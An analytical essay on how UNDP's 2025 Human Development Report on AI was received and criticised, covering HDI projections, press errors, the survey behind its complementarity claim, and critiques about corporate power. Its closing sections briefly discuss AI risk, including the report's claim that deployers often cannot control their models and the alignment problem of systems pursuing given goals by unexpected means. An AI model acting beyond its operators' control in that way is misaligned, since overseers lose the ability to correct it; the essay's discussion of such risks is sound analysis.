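# Reception, criticism and policy use of UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report on AI

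## What the report says and how it was received at launch

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Report since 1990. The series covers human development, which means widening people's freedoms and capabilities to live lives they value, as distinct from growth in income alone. An edition usually pairs a long essay on one theme with new figures for the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. The 2025 edition, UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), came out on 6 May 2025 and is about artificial intelligence. It is the second of three reports on development through uncertainty. The first, for 2023/2024, was about political polarization, and the third, published in December 2026, was about people and nature.

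The Human Development Report Office (HDRO), a unit inside UNDP with editorial independence, wrote the report. Its director, Pedro Conceição, was the lead author. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, and the Stanford economist Michael Spence co-chaired the advisory board. The 19 other members include the economists Kaushik Basu and Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, IBM's head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, and Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire. HDRO thanks the board for helping with the framing and analysis but says it lists the members "not to implicate them in the findings". The governments of Japan, South Korea and Portugal contributed money.

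According to a disclaimer in the opening pages, the report's findings, analysis and recommendations are not the official position of UNDP or of the member states on its Executive Board. The report is closer to research that UNDP pays for, publishes and promotes without adopting. But Achim Steiner, who headed UNDP at the time, wrote the foreword and supplied the quotations that newspapers used, so readers of the coverage could easily mistake the report for UN policy.

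Conceição's team starts with poorer countries, where factory work and exports used to create jobs at scale. UNDP says creating jobs this way is getting harder because outside finance is short, automation has taken some of the manufacturing work and trade tensions limit exports. AI could make it harder still if employers use it mainly to replace people. The worst case is what the economist Daron Acemoğlu calls "so-so AI", which cuts jobs without raising productivity. AI could also make job creation easier if people use it to do things that neither they nor the machines could do as well alone. The team thinks the outcome depends on what people, firms and governments decide, so it declines to forecast AI's effects and asks which choices would make AI work for people.

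The recommendations fall into three areas. In a "complementarity economy", policies and incentives lead people and AI to work together more than they compete. These include tax and spending measures that favour using AI to help workers, negotiation between employers and unions, and support for people who lose their jobs. "Innovation with intent" means steering what developers build, partly through new benchmarks that test what a model adds to human development as well as how it scores against people. "Capabilities that count" covers education and health, where HDRO wants AI to adapt lessons to the pupil and help scarce medical staff reach more patients.

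### The "35-year low"

Much of the launch coverage led with the Human Development Index (HDI) rather than AI. The HDI is the geometric mean of three scores, for health, education and income, which HDRO calculates from four indicators it takes from other international bodies. The health score uses life expectancy at birth. The education score combines the years of schooling that a child starting school can expect with the average years completed by adults aged 25 and over. The income score uses gross national income per person, which UNDP adjusts for price differences between countries. An HDI of 0.800 or more counts as "very high". In the 2025 tables, Iceland ranked first at 0.972 and South Sudan last at 0.388. The world value for 2023 was 0.756.

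The HDI formula does not measure AI, people's control over their own lives, or what pupils learn in class. Its education component counts years of schooling, though HDRO itself wants schools to move beyond simply adding years. The slowdown in the HDI therefore provides context for the argument about AI but cannot be used as evidence for or against it.

GIPI's *Human development progress slows to a 35-year low*, which looks like a copy of UNDP's launch press release, uses "35-year low" to describe the speed of progress. UNDP still expected the world's HDI for 2024 to be the highest ever. The 35-year comparison leaves out 2020 to 2022, since the index fell in 2020 and 2021. The 2024 figure was a projection, and the report's official series, UNDP's *Human Development Index trends, 1990–2023*, ends in 2023.

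This projection was the basis for the warning that the world might reach the 0.800 threshold decades late. According to an endnote in UNDP's overview, the world could have reached it by 2030 if the index had kept to its pre-2020 trend, and would reach it in 2033 on the 2021–2024 trend. If the much slower pace of 2023–2024 persists, the delay "may extend to three decades".

A rough calculation shows why the last of these is so far from the other two. The gap between 0.756 and 0.800 is 0.044. The world would close it in roughly 9 years at 0.005 a year, about the average before the pandemic, but would need 44 years at 0.001 a year. UNDP's own projection is less simple than this. For instance, its 2030 date comes from a trend line that leaves out the pandemic dip, so it is a little sooner than a count from the actual 2023 value would give. But the delay of decades does come from a single annual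 change, and in May 2025 one of the two values used to calculate that change was still an estimate.

HDRO had a reason to think the slow pace might last. In the same endnote, it reports that life expectancy rose by 0.130 years for 2023–2024, against 0.267 a year between 1990 and 2019, and it expects slower gains to continue to 2050. Health is one of three equal parts of the HDI, and the formula spreads life expectancy over a scale of 65 years, from 20 to 85. Halving the yearly gain in life expectancy therefore cuts the world's yearly HDI gain by about 0.0007, which is perhaps a sixth of the drop from 0.005 to 0.001. The rest has to come from schooling and income, and the endnote has no forecast for either.

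The main text of the overview also makes a stronger claim than the endnote. It says, without any "if", that the very high HDI world "is projected to be delayed by decades". Steiner's foreword goes further and describes decades of progress as having "flatlined". Some of the overstatement that later appeared in newspapers was therefore already in the report. HDRO's web summary, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), promotes the report as an alternative to "trying vainly to predict what will happen" with AI, but the part of the launch that spread most widely was the prediction of a delay.

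### What the 2026 figures show

The next edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), allows a partial check. The report, which HDRO released on 1 December 2026, found that the world's HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the index began, excluding the pandemic years. At that pace, the world would reach 0.800 around 2060. UNDP's press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, adds that every developing region remains below its pre-2020 path, and that the least developed countries face a shortfall nearly 2.5 times that of the rich countries of the OECD. The number of people in multidimensional poverty, which covers several kinds of deprivation at once, has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

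The substance of the 2025 warning has held up fairly well, but the "35-year low" in the launch headlines no longer describes 2024. If 2025 was the slowest normal year, the gain in 2024 cannot have been smaller than the gain in 2025.

The size of the 2024 gain is harder to determine. The Indian politician Bhagatkar (2026), in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, cites UNDP's new table for world values of 0.763 in 2024 and 0.764 in 2025. The new 2024 value isn't comparable with the old 0.756 for 2023, because HDRO recalculates past years with each edition. For example, the 2025 report put India's HDI for 2023 at 0.685, while the 2026 report puts it at 0.692. Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) gives India's values in the new series as 0.699 for 2024 and 0.700 for 2025. India therefore gained 0.007 in 2024, but mixing the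 editions would double that figure to 0.014.

The new world values also fit the new date. Rising from 0.764 to 0.800 at 0.001 a year would take 36 years, ending in 2061. The projection is quite sensitive to the annual gain, though. Any gain between 0.0005 and 0.0015 rounds to 0.001, and over that range the wait runs from 72 years down to 24. UNDP presumably works with unrounded values, but revising one year's gain by 0.0005 would still move the date by decades. A second slow year is therefore better evidence that the slowdown will last than that the world will reach 0.800 in 2060.

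### How the press handled the condition

Launch coverage in May 2025 differed in how it presented AI. Euronews ran the headline that AI "could save us all", while the Indian magazine Down To Earth stressed the uncertainty about jobs. UN News carried UNDP's message. The Euronews headline fits poorly with Steiner's foreword to the report, which warns that a belief in AI alone as the answer to development problems "invites complacency".

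Accurate coverage of the index had to make clear that the growth for 2024 was projected and that Steiner's warning was conditional. The Nigerian news site Peoples Gazette did both, and also set aside the crisis years when describing that growth. In GIPI's version of the warning, Steiner said that the 2030 milestone "could slip by decades" if such sluggish progress became "the new normal".

Other headlines were less accurate. The Canadian site The Deep Dive used *Global Human Development Progress Hits Record Low, UN Data Shows*, although there were no data for 2024 yet. Gulan Media's headline, *Global Development Progress Slows in 2024, UN Warns of Decades-Long Backslide*, presented the 2024 estimate as fact and called a delay a backslide. UNDP expected the index to keep rising, but slowly.

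Some coverage dropped the condition again in December 2026. UNDP's press release this time began its sentence about 2060 with "at the current pace", and Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) kept the phrase there. Reuters left it out. Its story, which ran in Luxembourg as Chronicle.lu's *UN Report Shows Historic Low in Progress on Human Development* (2026), describes the index as "now projected" to reach the threshold in 2060, "30 years later than previously projected". UNDP had already raised a delay of up to three decades in May 2025, and the 2030 date comes from the pre-pandemic trend, but a reader of the Reuters story would suppose that UNDP had pushed the date back by 30 years since its last report. UNDP's own wording, "rather than around 2030 as previously projected", makes this mistake easy.

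Two other pieces made different kinds of slip. Rao (2026), in *Human development is falling decades behind*, compared the rise of 0.001 in 2025 with one of 0.005 "in 2019", but UNDP's figure is an average over the twenty years to 2019. The Belgian magazine MO* printed an Inter Press Service story, *Vooruitgang menselijke ontwikkeling op historisch dieptepunt* ("Progress in human development at a historic low"), that gave the date for reaching the HDI threshold as the date for meeting the world's 2030 goals on education, health and poverty. A world that reached the threshold of 0.800 could still miss every one of those goals, because an average can rise while many people stay poor. The 2025 tables include an inequality-adjusted index, on which the world's value falls from 0.756 to 0.590.

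### Governments, experts and insiders

Governments care about these reports partly because they rank countries. When the 2026 edition moved India into the "high" group for the first time, the health minister, J. P. Nadda, welcomed it. According to Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026), he saw it as a sign that progress towards the prime minister's vision of a developed India was finding "reflection in global reports". India's score was 0.700, exactly the threshold for that group. Whether its rank rose depends on the comparison. Bhagatkar notes a move from 130th in the previous report to 127th, while Makhana Mornings points out that in the revised figures India was 127th in both 2024 and 2025. Nadda was responding to the new classification, so his comments do not show what India's government thought of the 2025 report's argument about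 AI.

Much of the remaining comment on the 2025 report simply restates it. The Swedish research network SweDev says that its post, *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), summarises the press release. *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI’s Potential to Reignite Development*, from the Canadian think tank IISD, lists the three areas of action without assessing them. It also says that two-thirds of people are "hoping" to use AI within a year, whereas HDRO's survey asked how likely they were to use it. Posts like these spread the report's message, but they are not evidence that anyone has examined it and agreed.

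Some of the favourable writing comes from people with a stake in the report. Conceição himself wrote an article on it for the website of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The United Nations University, which is part of the UN system, has also published pieces on the report. UNDP's acknowledgements thank several of the university's staff, including Tshilidzi Marwala, whose work the report also cites.

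Praise from economists also needs to be checked for ties to the report. Besides Spence, Basu and Coyle, the advisory board included Ravi Kanbur, Haroon Bhorat and Marc Fleurbaey. HDRO thanks Anton Korinek and Anna Salomons, who both study AI and work, in a list of people who gave data, written contributions or reviews of draft chapters. Their involvement counts in the report's favour because it gave specialists a chance to catch mistakes before publication, but later praise from any of them would not be independent.

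## The claim that AI can complement workers, and the survey behind it

Much of the comment at the launch repeated the report's case for complementarity without examining it. The report treats a job as a bundle of tasks. UNDP notes that a radiologist has more than 12 tasks in the standard international classification of occupations and 30 in a US database, and reading scans is only part of the work. When a machine takes over one task, the worker keeps the others and often picks up new ones, such as checking the machine's results. Whether employers then want more workers or fewer depends partly on how customers respond when the service gets cheaper.

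HDRO uses air travel as its example. Jet engines made pilots much more productive and flying much cheaper, and people flew so much more that demand for pilots boomed. But employment can also fall when productivity rises. For example, AI might let each worker handle 25% more cases, and the price might fall in proportion, by 20%. Employment then stays level only if customers buy 25% more. If they buy 12% more, the employer needs about 10% fewer workers, and if they buy 40% more, it needs 12% more workers. HDRO says this responsiveness of demand to price, known as the price elasticity of demand, is generally low for healthcare but higher for radiology than for other health services, so radiology is a favourable example for the argument.

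Even when a machine can do a task, it may be cheaper to leave it to a person. UNDP cites Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who found that computer vision could affect 36% of private-sector jobs in the US but that automation made economic sense for only 8%. That gap could close as computing gets cheaper.

HDRO does not expect employers to choose augmentation on their own, based on the history of computerisation. For about 40 years after the first programmable computers, new tasks appeared roughly as fast as machines took over old ones in the rich countries that computerised quickly. Since the late 1980s, machines have taken over tasks faster than new ones have appeared in some of those countries. HDRO attributes part of this shift to institutions and policy, which governments can change, so it proposes tax and spending measures that include subsidies for firms that adopt AI to help workers.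 It is wary of a "robot tax" because it might hold back one field of technology, and thinks a broader tax on capital income could work better.

The aim of using AI to complement workers is to avoid "so-so AI", which is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Such AI saves employers a little money but barely lowers prices, so it creates little new demand for workers elsewhere.

### Radiologists, call centres and the "big unknown"

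In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that advances in medical imaging would make radiologists disappear within a decade. UNDP uses this as its main example of a failed forecast, because the world now has a shortage of radiologists. HDRO argues that the forecast failed because AI was no use for many of radiologists' tasks, interpreting its recommendations became a new task, and radiologists spent the time they saved on other work. The endnotes qualify this explanation with a study in which AI shortened reading times overall but lengthened them when it flagged an abnormality. HDRO also thinks demand for radiologists grew partly because AI made medical images more abundant.

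The best evidence that AI can help people at work comes from call centres. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), whose results UNDP reproduces, measured how many cases customer-service agents resolved per hour after their employer introduced an AI tool. The newest and least skilled agents improved most, while the gains among the most experienced were too small to detect. Other researchers have found similar patterns in writing, software development and consulting. HDRO suggests that AI could therefore spread expertise and narrow pay gaps, though it says nobody knows whether the pattern will last or whether it holds in more complex jobs. Measuring cases per hour also doesn't show how many agents the company will employ in future.

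For whole economies, HDRO applied a 2023 method by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond to job data from the International Labour Organization (ILO). At every level of the HDI, more jobs had potential for augmentation than for automation. But in the largest group of exposed jobs, which HDRO calls "a big unknown", AI could either augment or automate the work. UNDP presents this group as an opportunity to shape the future of work, but it could equally be a warning, because the method cannot predict what employers will do with these jobs. Exposure also differs from use, as women hold more of the jobs that AI could augment, but men report using AI more at work.

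### What the survey measured

HDRO commissioned a survey to find out what people expect of AI. According to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the polling firm GeoPoll ran it between November 2024 and January 2025, by telephone in 19 countries and through web panels in Germany and the United States. The country samples total 21,214 people, about 1,000 each. For some of the telephone surveys, GeoPoll dialled random numbers and used quotas to match the population by age, gender and education.

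UNDP reports in its overview that 61% of respondents expect augmentation and 51% expect automation, while "nearly 4 in 10" expect both. If the overlap is 39%, those who expect both are the largest group, while 22% expect only augmentation, 12% expect only automation and 27% expect neither. This fits an endnote in which HDRO says that most of those who expect any change expect both kinds, and that among the rest augmentation leads by roughly two to one. The ten-point lead for augmentation therefore comes entirely from the roughly one-third of respondents who expect only one of the two.

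The wording of the questions makes even that hard to interpret. The table lists the statements UNDP used and the percentage of respondents it counts as agreeing in each group of countries.

| HDRO's label | Statement | Low and medium HDI | High HDI | Very high HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | "Your current job will be significantly changed or replaced by AI" | 56.9 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Augmentation | "AI will help you find new job roles that currently do not exist" | 63.8 | 68.6 | 51.6 |
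| Productivity boost | "AI will increase your productivity at work" | 69.5 | 69.7 | 54.0 |

Augmentation normally means that AI helps a person do a task better, but the survey statement with that label is about finding a new kind of job, which is closer to job creation. The automation statement covers both losing a job and having it change significantly. A nurse who expects AI to take over her paperwork and leave her more time with patients could agree that her job will change significantly, and HDRO would count her as expecting automation. The productivity statement comes closest to the usual meaning of augmentation, but the headline comparison leaves it out.

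HDRO also counted half of the "neutral" answers as agreement in these figures. The headline percentages appear to include them too. Weighting the table's figures by the number of countries in each HDI group (eight very high, eight high, and five low and medium) gives averages of 61.0% for augmentation and 50.7% for automation, which match the headline numbers. If a fifth of respondents were neutral about new job roles, for example, half of them would account for 10 percentage points of the 61%, and only 51% would have called new roles likely. The split into 22% and 12% also assumes that HDRO treated neutral answers the same way when it calculated the overlap.

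UNDP says the 21 countries represent 63% of the world's population, but its averages give every country equal weight, so Comoros, with under a million people, counts as much as India. The 61% is therefore an average of 21 national results, and weighting by population could give a quite different figure. UNDP also pools countries by HDI, though Pakistan is the only one of the 21 with a low HDI in the report's own tables. The other four in its group, Bangladesh, Comoros, India and Nigeria, have medium scores. The survey is reasonable evidence that people in these five countries are more hopeful about AI and work than people in the eight richest, but it provides little evidence about low-HDI countries as a whole.

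HDRO also found that people who use AI more are more confident that it will raise their productivity. Using AI may build confidence, but people who already expect it to help are more likely to start using it, and a single round of interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of these limits came up when HDRO presented the survey to statisticians at a webinar in February 2026. It published its replies in UNDP's *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). One participant asked whether the survey covered what governments would do for people who lose their jobs to AI. HDRO answered that the survey covered only "perceptions, expectations, and experiences" and gave no direct evidence on government strategies or labour-market measures. Another asked why people in very high HDI countries expect to lose control over their lives as AI spreads, while people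 in poorer countries expect to gain it. HDRO suggested that people in very high HDI countries have seen more automation and more public debate about surveillance, while those in poorer countries hope for better access to services, but said this needs more research.

Those answers are fair, and they limit how far the survey supports the report's argument. The survey shows that many people are open to working with AI, which is useful for a government that wants public support, but it cannot show that AI will augment their work or that a tax change or union agreement would make this more likely.

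### Grigera's objections

Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London, criticised the report in "AI and Development: Free Choice or Laws of Motion?", a 2026 article in *Development and Change*. His broader complaint is about who gets to make the choices, but several of his points concern work. According to *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026), he distinguishes augmentation that widens a worker's discretion from augmentation that narrows it. An architect who tests designs with generative software gains options, whereas a council officer who used to write replies to residents may end up approving machine-written text. The officer might answer more letters in a day, which would count as a success in a study of output despite the loss of discretion.

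This objection is serious because checking AI's work is one of the main sources of new human tasks in the report. UNDP expects people to work as "explainers", who assess what AI produces before anyone acts on it, which is roughly what the council officer does. HDRO does recognise the danger. It wants policy to limit the ways AI curbs workers' agency, and the report includes a contribution by Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the ILO on car factories where automated systems set the pace and trace mistakes to individual workers. The report also recommends giving workers a say in how employers design and use such systems. But its headline evidence covers speed, employment and expectations, which wouldn't show whether a job had become worse to do. A government could therefore follow the advice and still end up with many jobs like the council officer's.

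Grigera's second criticism is of the radiology example. HDRO credits the continued demand for radiologists to the way AI fits into the job, while Grigera attributes it to limits on training places and to staff shortages. His explanation weakens the example considerably. If training limits keep the number of radiologists below what hospitals want, AI could greatly reduce the need for them and only shrink the shortage, leaving every radiologist with a job. Hinton's forecast was still wrong, but radiologists' continued employment does not show that AI complements them. Better evidence would be how their pay and the number of unfilled posts changed in hospitals that adopted AI, compared with similar hospitals that did not.

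King's Global Affairs also reports Grigera's point that radiologists have some of the highest burnout in medicine, and that one study found more burnout among those who use AI. UNDP mentions such a finding in its final chapter, but not in the passage that presents radiology as a success. It says the risk was greatest for radiologists with heavy workloads or little acceptance of AI. Such an association could also arise if overworked departments are quicker to buy AI.

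The disagreement about poor countries is narrower. In an endnote, HDRO says that AI makes it feasible to extend cancer screening to low-income countries where it was previously difficult. Grigera replies that these countries lack scanners, maintenance and staff who can take a usable image, and that software for reading images does not help a clinic that has no images to read. Elsewhere in the report, UNDP says that weak health infrastructure and staff shortages hold back AI in medicine, and it calls for community health workers trained to support screening. The report therefore addresses most of Grigera's objection, but the endnote's claim about screening is too strong as it stands.

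HDRO similarly qualifies the general argument. It says that augmentation "will not be automatic", that AI may replace whole occupations in future, and that automation tends to hurt existing workers even when the economy gains. An endnote cites evidence that generative AI was already reducing work and earnings for some online freelancers. These passages are more cautious than the foreword.

### Jobs in 2026

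Newer evidence gives the argument mixed support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The lack of widespread displacement is consistent with HDRO's rejection of forecasts of mass replacement. The gap for young workers fits its argument less well, because the call-centre study, which Brynjolfsson also co-wrote, had suggested that newcomers benefit most from AI. Both results can be true, because an employer may hire fewer new recruits if AI helps each of them do more work, and may also give AI the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn.

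Other countries' figures are less clear. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

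Software offers a more direct test of the idea that jobs are bundles of tasks. UNDP argued in 2025 that making software involves negotiation, testing with users and deciding what to build, as well as writing code. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This is roughly what we would expect if UNDP is right, because speeding up one task leaves the others as bottlenecks, but it does not show that people will keep doing those other tasks.

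There is still little sign of productivity gains across whole economies. HDRO admitted in 2025 that AI seemed to be "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A 2026 ILO review mentioned by King's Global Affairs found reliable gains mostly in controlled experiments on well-defined tasks. Fewer openings for beginners and no measurable boost to productivity are what so-so AI would produce, but a useful technology could produce the same results in its early years, while firms are still reorganising around it.

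None of this settles the report's central claim that choices determine how AI affects workers. The claim is hard to test as HDRO states it, because whether employers keep or cut staff, the result can be explained as a good or bad choice. A proper test would compare employers or countries that have similar AI but different taxes, subsidies or bargaining rules. Much of the current research instead compares occupations by their exposure to AI, which cannot show whether the policies HDRO recommends would work.

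### Whether AI can "frame problems"

The case for lasting complementarity also depends on people continuing to do some things better than machines. HDRO's candidates include deciding what the problem is, and UNDP says flatly that AI "cannot frame problems, as humans can do". The argument comes from a signed contribution by Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, who distinguishes solving a problem from judging which problems are relevant. He argues that some things matter to a living thing because it has to keep working to stay alive. An algorithm has no such stake, so nothing is relevant to it, and it can only solve problems within a frame that people have built.

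Even if Jaeger is right about living things, he gives a reason to think only that AI has no problems of its own, which is a weaker conclusion than HDRO's. An AI system might still learn which problems matter to people and suggest good ones, much as an adviser can spot a client's problem without sharing it.

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show how much it can do when people supply the problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the manuscripts, released that month, contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model did not have to decide which questions were worth asking, so these results do not refute Jaeger.

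But framing continues throughout the work, because anyone who proves a hard theorem has to decide along the way which smaller questions to pursue. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. People had posed the original question, but the model found the way to answer it, which surely involved some framing.

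Many mathematicians would still agree with HDRO about what matters. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but said the real goal is understanding. UNDP had warned in 2025 that AI in science might bring more results and less understanding. That is a good reason to keep people involved in research, but it protects workers in other fields less. A call-centre agent gets the problem from a customer, and a radiologist usually gets it from the doctor who ordered the scan, so an AI system that never chose its own problems could still do much of both jobs.

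## Who makes the choices, and how the report treats AI risk

HDRO's case on work assumes that governments and employers can choose how they use AI. It therefore argues at length against technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society in a fixed way whatever people decide. Someone who expects AI to end poverty by itself can be as deterministic as someone who expects it to make people redundant. Both treat the outcome as settled, which leaves little for policy to do. HDRO's main evidence against determinism is historical. Electricity raised productivity once firms had reorganised production around it. From the Industrial Revolution to the internet, people have organised against the worst effects of new technologies and won reforms. More recently, researchers and campaigners have exposed harm from facial recognition and from algorithms in criminal justice.

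According to King's Global Affairs, Grigera credits HDRO with no longer talking about technology as something that simply happens to the world, as international organisations used to, and with correcting forecasts that assume people will adopt whatever a machine can do. In *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, he accepts that employers use AI to tighten their control over workers, but criticises the assumption that they succeed in wearing down workers' ability to resist. He and HDRO agree that people can influence what AI does to society, but they disagree about which people can do so.

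### The word "we"

Grigera objects that HDRO writes as though humanity makes decisions about AI together. Workers dismissed by an algorithm, citizens under automated surveillance and civilians in wars where AI picks the targets have no part in the decision to use these systems. Steiner's foreword is easy to criticize on this point because it refers to "choices we make today" and pleads that "we must choose differently".

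The chapters are less naive than the foreword. In chapter 2, UNDP argues that civilians have already lost much of their freedom if they cannot know whether carrying a backpack or going out at night will lead a machine to class them as combatants. Chapter 5 is about power over people, which HDRO defines as the ability to affect their prospects, alter their options or influence what they believe and want. The stakes are higher when fewer people hold this power, when their decisions affect others more deeply and when those decisions reach into more parts of life. Each of Grigera's examples would count as high-stakes on at least one of these tests.

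HDRO's main example is the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, which has 5.24 billion users. Platforms usually tune these systems to keep people engaged because that sells advertising. HDRO calls this "a choice, a lucrative one". It also admits that most people have little direct say over algorithms and can often only accept a company's terms or stay off the platform. Grigera grants that HDRO asks who decides, but argues that answering properly would mean tracing the money, chips and data back to their owners.

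He also analysed the report's language. AI appears about ten times a page, and about twice a page it is the grammatical subject of verbs such as "surge", "promise" or "reshape". The firms behind the systems get passing mentions at most. For example, Steiner writes in the opening paragraph of the foreword that AI "surges forward" and "promises to redefine our future", though a few paragraphs later he writes that it "does not act independently of us".

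The counts are weaker evidence than that example, because any report about AI will mention it often. On these figures, AI is the subject in only about one in five mentions, and a sentence such as "AI shortens reading times" doesn't necessarily hide anyone's decision. A better test would be to check how often HDRO attributes companies' decisions to AI. "Passing mentions" is also an unfair description of chapter 5, where HDRO names Nvidia, Google and the chip-equipment maker ASML and discusses their market power.

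### How few companies

Two of the concentration figures in Grigera's critique come from the report, which took them from Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025). King's Global Affairs describes them as one company making 92% of the chips that train AI and three providers holding 67% of cloud computing. The original chip figure is Nvidia's share of worldwide revenue from graphics processors for data centres in 2023, so it excludes other kinds of AI chip and measures revenue rather than the number of chips. The cloud figure is the combined revenue share of Amazon (31%), Microsoft (25%) and Google (11%) in the first quarter of 2024.

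Grigera added that the United States and China account for 88% of relevant foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications, and that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014. UNDP describes the same market as one of "intense competition among dozens of AI labs", though it warns that this could change quickly if one model pulled far ahead. Both descriptions can be right, since companies can compete fiercely while most of the world's people have no influence over any of them.

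HDRO spends more of the report on AI's users than on its producers because most of the benefit of past inventions went to people other than the inventors. By one estimate it cites, digital entrepreneurs of the late 1990s kept only about 7% of the extra value that new digital firms created in the United States. If AI is similar, a poor country may gain more from using it well than from trying to build it. This is a good argument about money but a weaker one about power, because the owners of a platform could keep 7% of its value and still decide what billions of people read.

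### Whether the remedies match the diagnosis

The recommendations only partly follow from chapter 5. Bargaining between employers and unions would give workers some say in decisions that others now make for them, and audits could help people contest algorithmic decisions. UNDP also suggests that poorer countries share infrastructure and expertise and agree on common positions, which would give them more bargaining power with technology companies. But none of the three areas of action in the overview would change who owns the chips, the cloud services or the leading models. HDRO says that competition policy is the usual answer to concentrated markets and that AI may raise problems that such policy can't solve, but it offers no alternative.

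Small countries have the most to lose from this gap. A government can use tax and labour law to influence what local employers do with AI, but it has much less influence over a developer abroad. HDRO says that some countries have limited ability to affect how technology companies behave even within their borders, and that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have access to the computing power they need for complex work. The phrase "a matter of choice" fairly describes whether a bank in Nairobi automates its call centre, but it poorly describes Kenya's influence over the model the bank would use.

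Grigera warns that hopeful talk of choice could steer public and development money towards the companies that narrow everyone else's options. HDRO's proposed subsidies for AI that helps workers could have this effect, because recipients would probably spend some of the money on those companies' cloud services and models. A government could limit this by favouring open-source models, which HDRO thinks can increase competition, but these models often run on the same companies' cloud services.

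The World Socialist Web Site, a Marxist outlet, went further and accused the report of ignoring ownership and debt. The ownership charge is too strong, given the market shares in chapter 5, but it is reasonable as a comment on the remedies. The debt charge is stronger, at least for the overview, where HDRO mentions "inadequate external financing" but does not discuss what poor countries already owe.

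Other UN writing about the report has mostly kept its use of "we". An article from the United Nations University endorses the report's argument under the heading "The Choice Is Ours". UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* says more specifically that people shape AI through institutions, incentives and investment choices, and that the benefits depend partly on whose needs come first and whose voices count. This is closer to Grigera's question, but it does not identify who makes the investments.

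### How much the report says about risk

The people with the power to take risks with AI are often not the ones who would suffer if things went wrong. In the overview, UNDP says that arms races dominate headlines and policymakers fixate on risks, and that both are real but should not be "the whole story". UNDP's Human Development Report Office intends the report to supplement work on AI safety. In chapter 1, it calls preventing accidents and misuse "crucial" before turning to how people use AI.

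HDRO gives most space to risks that people already face: biased models, exclusion from the technology, loss of agency and concentrated power. It also covers misuse, including surveillance, autonomous weapons and political persuasion. In a box on violence against women, it reports that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of the people they target are women. HDRO is careful not to exaggerate the threat from political deepfakes, noting that half of the 78 that *Wired* magazine collected from elections in 2024 were not made to deceive.

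The report pays much less attention to catastrophic risk. In chapter 5's review of the field, HDRO gives AI safety two sentences, using the second only to add that it extends to "concerns over existential risk". HDRO opens chapter 1 by asking whether superintelligence might wipe out human civilisation, then sets the question aside because it does not want to predict the future. That isn't a good reason to set it aside, since people insure their houses without predicting a fire. Anyone who thinks the future is open should take the bad outcomes at least as seriously as someone who thinks it is fixed.

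Jayne Cravens, a consultant to non-profits who reviewed the report for Coyote Communications, liked it but found its warnings buried and its examples too few. Her point about warnings fits the treatment of control very well. The report makes the remarkable claim that those who build or deploy an AI model often cannot effectively control it, but only in passing, on page 137. Her point about examples fits the overview better than the chapters, which describe, for instance, how Togo used AI to find people who needed financial help during the pandemic and how a Māori organisation built an app to help revive its language.

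### Artificial general intelligence

The warning about control is hard to reconcile with Jaeger's contribution to the report. He argues that algorithms cannot frame problems. He also says that they do not want anything, so machines could conquer the world only if people instructed them to. He calls surveillance, automated warfare and the disruption of society potentially existential risks, but he blames them all on how people use AI.

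However, an AI system can do harm without having desires, because it may use unexpected means to pursue a goal that people gave it. In chapter 2, UNDP describes something like this as the alignment problem, which it traces to the computer scientist Norbert Wiener more than half a century ago. Developers train a system on certain tasks in a controlled setting, and people then use it for many others, where its behaviour may surprise them.

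HDRO's own spotlight on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks, instead compares computing machines by how many tasks they can do and how much human effort it takes to get them to do those tasks. The tabulating machine for the 1890 US census did one job. Later computers could do any task for which someone wrote a program, machine learning needed a set of examples for each task, and a language model needs only a prompt. AGI is the limit of this progress, where machines can do everything with minimal human effort, except for tasks that people value only when a person does them.

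Since society decides which tasks are economically valuable, HDRO concludes that AGI is "up to us, not the technology". People could let machines take over all economically valuable work, or they could stop pursuing AGI because they think machines already do enough. HDRO presents stopping for this reason as an expression of what people value, and contrasts it with stopping out of fear of the unknown, which is how it describes worries about existential risk.

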